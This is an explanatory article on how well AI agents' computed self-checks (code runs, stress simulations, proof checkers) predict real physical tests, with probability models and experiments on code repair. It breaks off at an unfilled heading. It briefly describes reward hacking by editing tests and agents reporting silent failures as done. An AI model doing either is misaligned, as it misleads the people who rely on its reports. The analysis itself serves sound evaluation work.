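# Can Code Execution, Tools and Simulators Replace Physical Tests When AI Agents Check Their Own Work?

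## What an agent's self-check is, and what a physical test adds

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in many steps and chooses each step as it goes. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in and produces text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or starting a simulation. People use agents to write software, design mechanical parts and set up physics calculations, and the agent usually tests its own result before reporting that it has finished. Nearly all of these tests run on a computer, even when the result concerns a metal part, a molecule or a robot.

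### The loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the model can request by name. The model receives a list of tools with their descriptions and required inputs, and writes a short structured request, for instance to run a certain test file. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In most coding agents, and in the robot system described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the task ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* adds that developers often also set a hard stop, such as a maximum number of rounds.

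The commands usually run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where a mistake can do little damage. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs with machine-checked proofs, gave the agent a budget of 250 steps and a container holding the project's files as they stood before the human fix. If the agent wrecks the container, someone deletes it and starts another. Wang and colleagues point out that a sandbox cannot contain a physical action, and that many physical actions cannot be undone.

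*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the full cycle. The task was to write a script that waits until a database is ready and then starts another program. The agent's first version used hand-written code to parse the database's address. Before finishing, the agent tried an address that included a port number and got an error that no database named "db:5432" existed, because the code had treated the host and port as the database's name. The agent replaced the hand-written code with a library, tested both the waiting and the starting again, and stopped.

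Trying the awkward address was a *self-check*, which is any test an agent runs on its own output before it declares the task finished. The error message was *execution feedback*, which is anything returned when code runs, including errors, outputs, test results and variable values. An *oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether an output is right, such as a test suite, a reference solution or an instrument reading. Agents often write their own oracle, so researchers grade the same output with a *hidden evaluator*, an oracle the agent cannot see. A *false pass* is a wrong output that a check accepts, and a check's *pass reliability* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. A *silent failure* is an output that looks valid and that the agent declares finished, but that breaks a requirement. *Reward hacking* is satisfying the check without doing what its designers wanted it to measure,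 for example by editing the test.

Pass reliability matters more than it may seem to, because agents retry. Wang and colleagues model a step that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and a check that judges each attempt correctly with probability *α*. The agent repeats the step whenever the check reports failure, rightly or wrongly, so the chance of a repeat is *r* = *p*(1−*α*) + (1−*p*)*α*. The chance of a true success within *k* attempts is then *pα*(1−*r*^*k*)/(1−*r*). Put in *p* = 0.85 and *k* = 5. A perfect check lifts the step to 99.99%, a check that is right nine times in ten lifts it to 98%, and a coin flip lowers it to 82%, worse than not checking at all. Over twenty such steps in a row, the agent with the nine-in-ten check finishes 67% of tasks, and an agent without any check finishes 4%. As *k* grows, the formula approaches *pα*/(*pα* + (1−*p*)(1−*α*)), which is exactly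 the pass reliability, so no amount of retrying gets an agent past it. (The model treats the check's mistakes as independent coin flips. Real checks tend to miss the same thing every time.)

Good checks are easy to get in software. A finished process returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and a failed test prints where it failed. A robot gets no such number when it closes its gripper, and it may be holding the cup, only its rim, or nothing. Someone has to build the check with cameras or force sensors, or have a person look.

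*Physical verification* means measuring the real object, material, organism or robot that a claim is about. It takes time and money and sometimes destroys the object, so agents mostly rely on a *proxy check*, which tests something easier to compute than the property that matters. Proxy checks often use a *simulator*, a program that predicts how a system would respond, based on equations, recorded data or a learned model. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between the prediction and what the real system does.

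### Four checks on one bracket

Suppose someone asks an agent for an L-shaped aluminium bracket to hold a 40 kg pump. The request specifies a 60 by 40 mm base, an upright wall 8 mm thick and the positions of the bolt holes, and says the bracket must not bend permanently. The agent writes the part as code for computer-aided design (CAD) software, which builds a digital solid from it. The agent can then check the part in four ways, each needing more resources than the one before. Real design agents start with the checks that need the fewest resources. The agent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), for example, gets free checks on rules and geometry before any simulation runs.

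Running the code takes almost no effort. If it produces a solid, the agent has made no syntax error, has called functions that exist and has described a shape the software can build. But code for a bracket with its holes 5 mm too far apart runs just as cleanly. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026) observe in *Done Is Not Correct*, whose test tasks include an L-bracket much like this one, that crashes are easy to catch. The more serious failure is when the agent confidently reports "done" for a part that builds and renders plausibly but has its bolt circle on the wrong diameter.

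The agent can also have the CAD software measure the solid. Because the software stores a part as exact surfaces and edges, it can return the overall lengths, the radius and position of every hole, the volume and the centre of mass, and the agent can compare each with its permitted tolerance. These measurements are close to the best evidence available that the digital shape has an 8 mm wall, but they don't show whether the agent misread the request. In the L-bracket task of Rodrigues and colleagues, the wording left open whether the 8 mm wall stands inside the 60 by 40 mm footprint, for an overall depth of 40 mm, or outside it, for 48 mm. Their automatic grader used 40 mm, while a practising engineer who hadn't seen the grader's verdicts used 48 mm. Ten of their fourteen disagreements over 81 parts came from this task, in which neither had made a measurement error.

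A part with the correct dimensions may also be too weak. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, give the example of a vehicle frame that closely matches a reference shape but has a member that buckles at a quarter of its rated load. To check the bracket's strength, the agent runs a stress simulation. The standard method, finite element analysis, divides the solid into a mesh of small pieces and solves for the stress and movement in each. The bracket passes if the highest stress stays below the metal's yield stress, the point beyond which the metal bends permanently.

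The simulation shows only that the equations predict no permanent bending if the metal's strength, the load's position and the way the bolts hold are as the agent assumed. Any of these assumptions can be false. The agent may also have fixed the wrong face in place or left out a load, and the simulation will often run anyway. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists the case of an acceptable material value assigned to the wrong region. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) documents a furnace simulation in which a model swapped the radial and axial directions at the start, and the mistake went undetected through later stages until it forced a rebuild of the geometry at stage six. Near the sharp inner corner of an L-shaped part, the computed stress also depends heavily on how fine the mesh is and how the software extracts the value. This is a familiar problem, which *A Constrained Natural-Language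 Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) calls easy to miss in automated pipelines.

Finally, a machinist mills the bracket, and someone bolts it to a test frame and pulls on it. General Electric load-tested brackets for a jet engine in a 2013 contest among human designers that drew almost 700 entries. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, by Carter, Erno and colleagues, describes the judging. Starting with the lightest entry, the judges checked that each design fitted inside the original part's outline, then simulated four load cases, treating the bolts and mounting surfaces as perfectly rigid. They stopped when ten designs had passed. They then 3D-printed the ten in titanium and loaded them, watching for the point where the curve of load against displacement left a straight line. The top three brackets showed no measurable permanent deformation,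 but some of the others did, even though all ten had passed the simulation. A news item from GE (2013) reported that only one of the ten failed under pulls of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds, perhaps because it didn't count slight bending as failure.

Carter and colleagues do not say why some of the brackets bent. Weak metal does not seem the likely cause, because the team printed test bars beside the brackets and measured the yield stress that the rules had assumed. Other possible causes are the rigid bolts, differences between the printed shape and the drawing, flaws inside particular brackets, or an error in the simulation. A load test can reveal an error that nobody thought to look for without showing what the error is.

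The physical test can miss problems too. It shows that one bracket held one set of loads on one day, but not whether the twentieth bracket from the same workshop would hold, or whether this one would after a year of vibration. If the technicians build the test fixture from the agent's own drawing, the test can miss even the confusion between 40 and 48 mm, which is then discovered only when someone fits the bracket to the pump.

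### Verification and validation

Engineers who work with simulations use two terms for part of this, verification and validation. *What is Verification and Validation?*, from NAFEMS, the international association for engineering simulation, gives the usual definitions. Verification determines whether a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. In the trade magazine Machine Design's plainer version, verification checks whether the engineers solved the equations correctly, and validation checks whether they solved the correct equations.

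For the bracket, refining the mesh until the peak stress stops changing is verification. Comparing the predicted sag with a gauge reading on the loaded bracket is validation. NASA (2026), in its handbook for models and simulations, warns that a stable, converged solution does not guarantee accuracy, and that only comparison with empirical data can establish it. It also recommends verifying first. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a mismatch may blame the physics for a coding error, or may find agreement and wrongly conclude that no errors remain. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) also lists measurement uncertainty as a source of mismatch, along with numerical error, uncertain inputs and a wrong model.

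Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, note that verification and validation both assume the input file states the equations its author intended. When a language model writes the file, someone has to check that assumption first. In one of their illustrations, five simulations of heat-like diffusion in a cavity each depart from the request in one way, and all five run to completion with plausible-looking results.

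AI researchers use "verification" for almost any check on an output. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, cautions that systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently from simulation engineers. Physical verification, as defined above, is closer to what simulation engineers call validation, because both involve measuring the real thing.

### Three kinds of claim

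How much a computed check can settle depends on what the agent is claiming.

Some claims are about programs or mathematics. If an agent claims that its function returns a sorted list, the code it runs is what the claim is about. The agents in *SWE-Proof* can submit their own file to a proof checker, and the verdict applies to that file, so there is no separate object to measure. These checks can still miss errors, because a test suite tries only some inputs and a specification can be wrong, but a physical test would not help with either problem.

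A claim about the pump bracket is a claim about a modelled physical system. The equations are well known, and engineers have compared their solutions with measurements many times. A simulation can therefore be good evidence, as long as the case resembles ones that have been measured.

Other claims are about systems nobody has modelled well, such as how a new protein behaves in a living cell, whether a gripper will hold a wet cloth, or how people will react to a message. The basic physics may be familiar, but no model predicts the particular outcome, usually because too many relevant details are unknown. An agent can still run a computational check that passes, but it has little reason to think the claim will therefore hold in the real world.

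How well an agent can check its work varies more within a single job than between professions. An agent can compute the volume of a digital bracket and model its strength under a steady load, but it can only guess whether a hurried technician will mount the bracket upside down. Reporting all three as "checked" obscures how much the evidence for each differs.

### The question in testable form

Experiments can show for which claims, and within what range of conditions, passing a computed check predicts passing a physical test, but they can't settle whether simulations are trustworthy in general.

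Answering this question takes paired data, with the same designs going through both the check and the test. Pass reliability, with a measurement as the oracle, is the share of designs passing the computed check that also pass the physical test. It has to be compared with the share of designs failing the computed check that would have passed the physical test anyway. If the two shares are equal, the check doesn't help predict the test result. The GE contest provides only the first share, because the judges built no designs that the earlier checks had rejected. They did concede that some of the entries they rejected for exceeding the original outline would probably have fitted on the engine.

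The range of conditions matters just as much. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of inputs in which a model's responses compare well with the data or system engineers judge it against. A simulator that has matched tests only on milled aluminium brackets at room temperature has not been validated for printed titanium at 300 °C.

Optimisation tends to push designs towards the edge of that region. The GE judges worked upwards from the lightest entry, so their ten finalists were the designs with the least metal to spare. Even a small error in the simulated stress could mean that a bracket that passed in simulation would bend in reality. An agent that keeps trimming a part as long as it passes the simulation also produces a design with little metal to spare. A simulator's pass results may therefore be less reliable for such an agent's parts than its record on ordinary, generously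 built parts suggests.

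## Theory: what a passed check can establish

Suppose the workshop that will mill the pump bracket has two aluminium plates in stock, one sound and one with a void where the bracket's inner corner will be. A bracket milled from the sound plate will hold, and one milled from the other will crack. Whichever plate the machinist picks up, the agent's files contain the same drawing, the same handbook value for the alloy's strength and the same 40 kg pump mass, so the stress simulation returns the same number and the agent reports a pass.

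### Two worlds with the same data

A computed check uses only the data it is given. If two possible worlds have the same data but different outcomes, no computation on that data can tell them apart.

Information theory has an exact form of this argument, the data-processing inequality. Write *W* for the state of the world that matters (sound plate or flawed plate), *D* for everything the check reads, and *C* for the verdict. They form a chain, *W* → *D* → *C*, in which the verdict depends on the world only through the data. The mutual information *I*(*W*;*D*) measures, in bits, how much learning *D* reduces the uncertainty about *W*. It is zero when the two are independent. The inequality is

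*I*(*W*;*C*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*D*).

The inequality holds because the information that data and verdict jointly carry about the world equals both *I*(*W*;*D*) + *I*(*W*;*C*|*D*) and *I*(*W*;*C*) + *I*(*W*;*D*|*C*), where the bar means "given that one already knows". The verdict adds nothing for someone who already has the data, so *I*(*W*;*C*|*D*) is zero. Since *I*(*W*;*D*|*C*) can't be negative, *I*(*W*;*C*) can't exceed *I*(*W*;*D*).

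If half the plates in the workshop have a void, the chance that a given plate has one is still one half after the simulation passes. A finer mesh, a larger language model or more computing time changes only how *C* is computed from *D*, whereas an ultrasound scan of the plate changes *D* itself.

However, the inequality does not account for the effort of working out an answer. The number 8,051 already determines whether it is prime, but most people need a while to find that it is 83 times 97. Similarly, for claims about programs and mathematics, there is no alternative state of the world to rule out, and one finds the answer by computing.

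### Measurements stored in a simulator

The plate example slightly understates what simulators can establish, because *D* contains more than a drawing. The handbook strength comes from pulling metal bars until they stretched permanently, and engineers trust the equations of elasticity because real beams have bent as the equations predicted. A simulator stores these past measurements in its equations and parameters, so *I*(*W*;*D*) can be large before anyone physically tests the new part.

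The same notation gives a condition for skipping a test. Let *T* be the reading the test would produce. The information the test adds to the existing data is *I*(*W*;*T*|*D*). If engineers can predict the reading closely from *D*, this quantity is near zero and they can skip the test. The sag of an ordinary milled bracket under a steady load is almost that predictable. The void is much less predictable, because measurements on other plates reveal at best how often voids occur.

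All of this holds only under the conditions for which the simulator has been validated. For example, a strength law that ignores temperature and one in which the metal weakens above 100 °C both fit every room-temperature test, and running more simulations with the first law will never reveal the difference.

### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) went further, concluding from arguments of this sort that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean showing that a model is true, whereas engineers mean only showing that it solves its equations correctly. Much of their concern was with groundwater models, which the United States was then using to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain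 in Nevada.

Their argument starts from closed systems such as logic and mathematics, where one can prove a statement because the symbols fix everything relevant. A groundwater model also needs the porosity and conductivity of the rock in every cell of its grid. The cells are metres to kilometres across, the samples are much smaller, and knowing every value perfectly would mean mining out the region. So if a prediction fails, the modeller often can't tell whether the main hypothesis or a side assumption was wrong. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output (the two-worlds argument applied to theories) and two errors can cancel, making a faulty model look right. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as in "If it rains, I stay at home; I am at home; therefore it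 is raining."

Oreskes and colleagues also object to how modellers test in practice. Modellers calibrate a model by tuning its parameters until the output fits the observations. Some hold back part of the data and call the later comparison "verification", but the model usually fits the held-back data poorly, so they tune it again and those data become part of the calibration. In a review of five studies that checked past groundwater forecasts, no model had predicted accurately. Oreskes and colleagues hold that agreement with observations can confirm a model only to a degree, which rises with the number and variety of observations, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further study, for instance by showing which data are most needed.

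Engineers have conceded part of this. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that verification in the engineering sense can reach a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. Another common reply, found in TU Delft's engineering text *Verification, Calibration and Validation*, is that a model needs only enough accuracy for the question at hand. Oreskes and colleagues had already asked who decides what is adequate. The customer can decide for a pump bracket, but it is much less obvious who decides for a waste store. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists similarly split, with some calling validation essential and others calling it impossible.

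The logic of the 1994 paper seems right, but it applies to physical tests as well as simulations, so it gives no reason to favour measurement. Inferring that the next bracket will hold because yesterday's did is the same fallacy. In practice, though, engineers can load a hundred brackets to failure and count how often the simulation was right, which they can't do with aquifers. That count yields a probability, which is the most that either kind of evidence can give.

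### What a pass is worth

Pass reliability follows from three numbers. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct before any check, *t* the share of correct outputs that pass, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

pass reliability = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1−*p*)).

A reliability figure for a check is incomplete without a description of the work being checked, because the share of passed outputs that are correct depends on how many were correct to begin with. Suppose a check passes 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are correct, it passes 270 correct outputs and 280 wrong ones, so 49% of the outputs that pass are correct. If 800 of 1,000 are correct, the same check passes 720 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so 90% of those that pass are correct. Measured figures come later,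 with the audits of recorded runs.

The rejected outputs shift too. In the first batch 7% of them were correct after all, and in the second 40% were.

When most outputs are wrong, catching more of the wrong ones improves pass reliability far more than rejecting fewer correct ones. In the batch with 300 correct outputs, raising *t* from 90% to 100% lifts pass reliability only from 49% to 52%. Reaching 90% requires cutting *f* from 40% to about 4%. *T1* (2025) proves a similar result for a toy case in which the generator is right half the time: of two checks, the one that rejects more wrong outputs gives the better chance of picking a correct output from any pool of two or more.

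The literature uses "false positive rate" for two different quantities, so compatible results can look contradictory. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produce more false positives, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs is wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the rate rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, meaning that a larger share of the stronger model's wrong programs passes. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and all correct programs pass, then Iyengar's two rates imply that 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model's passes are more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even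 though a larger share of them passes.

### Why retrying does not get past the ceiling

Now let the agent retry until something passes. Each attempt ends in a correct pass with probability *a* = *tp*, and in a pass of any kind with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1−*p*). The chance that the agent has submitted a correct output within *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1−*s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the pass reliability, which does not depend on *N*. The second is the chance that at least one attempt has passed, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The pass reliability is therefore the ceiling on the chance of a correct submission, as in Wang and colleagues' robot model, but here with separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. For the check above with *p* = 30%, one attempt yields a correct submission 27% of the time, two attempts 39%, five attempts 48%, and a million attempts 49%. The chance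 of a wrong submission also rises, from 28% with one attempt to 51% with a million. Rejected attempts do not affect the one finally accepted, so an accepted submission is equally likely to be correct however many attempts came before it.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on short programming exercises. They sampled at least 50 programs per task from each model, and at least 200 on one of the two benchmarks. They then ran the programs that passed the exercise's original tests against a much larger hidden test suite. One function that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers, but it had passed because the original tests contained only integers. For the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so even unlimited retries would not have let them match it.

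Across a set of tasks the picture gets worse with each retry, because the easy tasks drop out early. The same paper has a small model of this, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B. Of the tasks, 58% are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. Every correct program passes, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the arithmetic gives:

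| Attempt that passes | Chance, before this attempt, that the task is hard | Pass reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

By the third attempt, a wrong pass is more likely than a correct one (21% against 15%). If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. In the actual data, when the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models the paper plots.

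When an agent makes only one attempt, a check can't add successes. Iyengar reports a software-repair case in which filtering single attempts through a language-model judge cut the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and the agent had no others to submit.

The ceiling assumes that attempts at a task are independent. An agent that learns from an error message can raise *p*, which also raises the ceiling.

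### Errors that the work and its check share

Bayes' rule also shows how much a second check helps. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, their pass rates multiply. Two independent checks with the 90% and 40% rates pass 81% of correct outputs and 16% of wrong ones. When 30% of outputs are correct, this raises pass reliability from 49% to 68%, and a third independent check raises it to 83%. If the second check is a copy of the first, reliability stays at 49% however often the agent runs it.

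Agents often write checks that copy their own mistakes. Suppose a customer wants a bracket 40 mm deep, but the agent misreads the request, draws it 48 mm deep and then writes a test for 48 mm. For this kind of mistake, a wrong output passes as often as a right one, so *t* = *f*, the two rates cancel in the formula, and pass reliability equals *p*, the same as without the check. The check may still catch a mistyped digit, which makes it look useful.

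Iyengar measured how much error eight language models shared when judging answers to mathematics problems. The judges accepted wrong answers about 51% of the time on average. Six or more of them accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent. Asking nine times and taking the majority vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and brought no real gain in correct submissions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised correct submissions by up to 4.8 percentage points. The number of judges is therefore a poor guide, and one has to measure how much error they share in each setting.

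A simulation often shares an assumption with the design it is used to check. If an agent designs a bracket assuming the bolts are rigid, a second solver that reads the same input file will agree with the first even if they aren't. Even a load test with crude instruments is useful here, because its errors have other causes.

### Picking the best of many

Agents often generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Then the winner's expected true quality is half its score. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score, and this holds for the winner too because it is chosen by score alone. If the variances differ, the fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two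 variances.

Scores and true quality are given here in standard deviations of true quality. The best-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 on average, and its true quality averages about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, those averages rise to about 5.5 and 2.7. The larger search finds a better design, but it also widens the gap between score and true quality from about 1.8 to 2.7. If an engineer needs a true quality of at least 2 and accepts the best of 100 candidates because it scored 3.5, the design will fall short more often than not.

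The agent can average out random noise in the simulation by running the winning design again, but the rerun will reproduce any error that comes from how the simulator treats that particular shape.

The factor of one half depends on the bell-shaped curves. If a bug makes a few designs look enormously strong, a large enough search will select one of them, and the top score is then weaker evidence of a good design than a middling score. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest scores. On the mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for judges' votes. On GPQA, it was right 43% of the time, less than the 46 to 49% from asking a single judge once.

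### Proof and specification

Put *f* = 0 into the formula and pass reliability is 100% for any *p* above zero. A proof checker comes very close to this, which is why an agent can retry a proof for as long as someone pays for the computing. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The result can cover infinitely many cases. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes an AI that translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean, ran the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. (A proof is only as good as its checker, and Lean (2026) had to fix a kernel bug in July that let a malicious program pass off a false theorem.)

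The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement supplied, but not whether that statement is the one anyone wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n*. The statement compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

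That slip does no harm, since nobody will find a proof, but a slip that makes a statement easier to prove than intended does. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* include among these harmful slips vacuous statements, which have conditions that nothing can satisfy. For example, a theorem about all brackets with a wall both under 5 mm and over 8 mm thick is true whatever it claims about their strength, because no such bracket can exist. A correct statement can also cover less than a reader supposes. Of 290 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one of them, on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore says that an expert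 should confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, unless the statement is already in Lean's vetted library.

Checking that the definitions are right is quick for short statements. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that they are right.

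The specification for a physical claim has to describe the world accurately, and a proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether it does. A proof that a finite element program solves its equations to within a stated error for every input file would complete verification in the engineer's sense, but it would not show whether a model that treats the bolts as rigid is accurate.

### Operations and seconds

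A result from November 2026 shows where the division lies when the subject is itself a computation. The discrete Fourier transform, used in MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones, converts *N* samples of a signal into the strengths of *N* frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965 and takes about *N* log *N* operations. OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *N*√(log *N*). In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) explains that the result counts gates, each of which forms a weighted sum of two values already available. At least a constant times *N*√(log *N*) gates are necessary, and *N*(log *N*)^(½+ε) are enough for any ε above zero. Lean has checked the proofs of both bounds.

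The proof thus establishes how the number of operations grows for every possible method within that model, but not how many seconds a transform takes. Gate counts leave out moving data and reading memory, which dominate the running time of real implementations, and the weights may be huge or sensitive to rounding errors. The paper also gives no explicit constant for the faster method. With a million samples, the logarithm is close to 20, and replacing it with its square root divides the count by about 4.5. Maier therefore puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four or five, before constants. If the new method's constant were 100 times that of the old one, it would be faster only for signals of more than 2^10,000 samples, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called an October forerunner faster "in some VERY theoretical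 sense". Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of this year's new AI-found algorithms "galactic", a programmers' word meaning that their constants are too large for them to help at any practical size.

A program's running time in seconds depends on the hardware. The same source code can run at different speeds on two laptops with different memory, and nothing in the code shows which laptop will run it, so the problem is the same as with the two plates. Someone has to run the program and time it. That run is a physical test, because the claim is about the machine and the clock reading is new data from it. Timing the program on a developer's workstation measures that workstation and is only a proxy check for the phone that will run it.

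## Controlled experiments: does running the code help a model repair it?

A language model often produces a correct answer without being able to recognise it. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave two models 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and drew eight solutions per problem from each. GPT-5.4-mini found the correct answer at least once on 47 problems, but when it had to choose among its own eight answers with no outside check, it chose correctly on only 36. That is 36% of the improvement over a single sample that perfect choosing would have brought. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. The gap was wider for the model that was better at solving the problems. Letting a stronger model from another family choose raised the score by 3.5 percentage points, and letting a weaker one choose lowered it by 2.3, but those changes amount to only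 three and two problems out of 86.

Running a program is a better way to check it than rereading it. In the usual experiment on program repair, a model writes a short program and, if the program fails a test, tries again with feedback. This feedback ranges from only the fact that the program failed to a record of every variable.

### Is feedback worth more than another attempt?

An early version of this loop was Self-Debugging. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, compared several kinds of feedback. The simplest was a sentence giving the verdict, right or wrong. The next added the results of the unit tests, which are small tests that each compare one output with an expected value. On top of that, the model could explain its code line by line, as programmers sometimes do to a rubber duck, or write out an execution trace, a step-by-step account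 of what the program does when it runs. (The model made up this trace by reading the code. Nobody recorded it from a real run.)

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. GPT-4 attempted MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and Codex, an older OpenAI model, translated C++ functions into Python.

| Feedback | GPT-4, Python exercises | Codex, translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (one attempt) | 72.8 | 80.4 |
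| Verdict only | 78.8 | 89.3 |
| Unit test results | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Test results and explanation | 80.4 | 92.5 |
| Test results and model-written trace | 80.2 | 87.9 |

GPT-4 gained six points on the exercises from learning only that a program had failed, and less than two more from seeing how it failed. Running the tests mattered a great deal in code translation. GPT-4's score rose from 77.3% to 90.4% with test results and explanations, but reached at most 78.4% when it had to judge its translations by reading them.

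The baseline in the table allowed only one attempt, though, and a second would have solved some of the failed problems even without feedback. Chen, Lin and colleagues compared repair with drawing more samples. On a benchmark of database queries, repairing one draft did as well as taking a vote among 16 samples. But that benchmark supplied no tests, so voting could not reliably pick out a correct query from the 16.

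*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made a stricter comparison. It counted every repair as one more program and compared the results with those from the same number of fresh programs, run against the same tests. On 300 interview and competition problems from the APPS collection, GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each once, for up to 20 programs per problem. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Starting with more drafts helped more than repairing the same draft repeatedly, presumably because at least one draft was then more likely to be nearly right.

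They also tested whether the model's diagnosis was the weak point. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations of what was wrong with 40 failing GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs from either their explanations or its own. Its repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. The failing programs and the repair model were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the diagnosis. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

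### A placebo for feedback

Even when the number of attempts is equal, the effect of feedback is hard to separate from the effect of seeing the failed program, because models normally receive both together. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated them by including a placebo condition. Small models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) worked on 378 Python exercises and could retry each up to eight times. In one condition, the model saw only the original task again. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. A third condition added the real test output, and a fourth added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words first.

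The smallest model solved 74.9% of the exercises with fresh attempts and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. Real feedback scored 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters, all four conditions scored between 80% and 83%, with no significant differences. Test output never did detectably better than the placebo.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh attempts. Copying a draft does less harm when the draft is nearly right, which would explain why the loss is smaller in more capable models.

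İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found more value in the test output, again with very small models. The experiment used 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed. Models shown their failed program solved 8 of them. Adding facts from the run raised this to 26, while adding generic bullet points in the same layout raised it only to 11. Sampling afresh also solved 26. The two experiments disagree about whether the content of feedback matters to small models, and İşcan's advantage for real facts reversed in a small separate sample. Feedback did not beat starting again in either experiment.

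Among the models tested in one study, the larger ones generally gained more from repairing their code than the smallest did. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair, in which a model gets up to five attempts and sees its error messages, with five independent samples. It tested four models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 79.9% of the problems with independent samples and 76.8% with repair. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with independent samples, a difference of four problems, and repair used less than half as much text. Repair also did better with Llama 4 Scout and tied with Qwen3 32B. The comparison is slightly uneven because the repair runs always took the model's most probable output, while the independent samples included some randomness.

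### Tests the model writes itself

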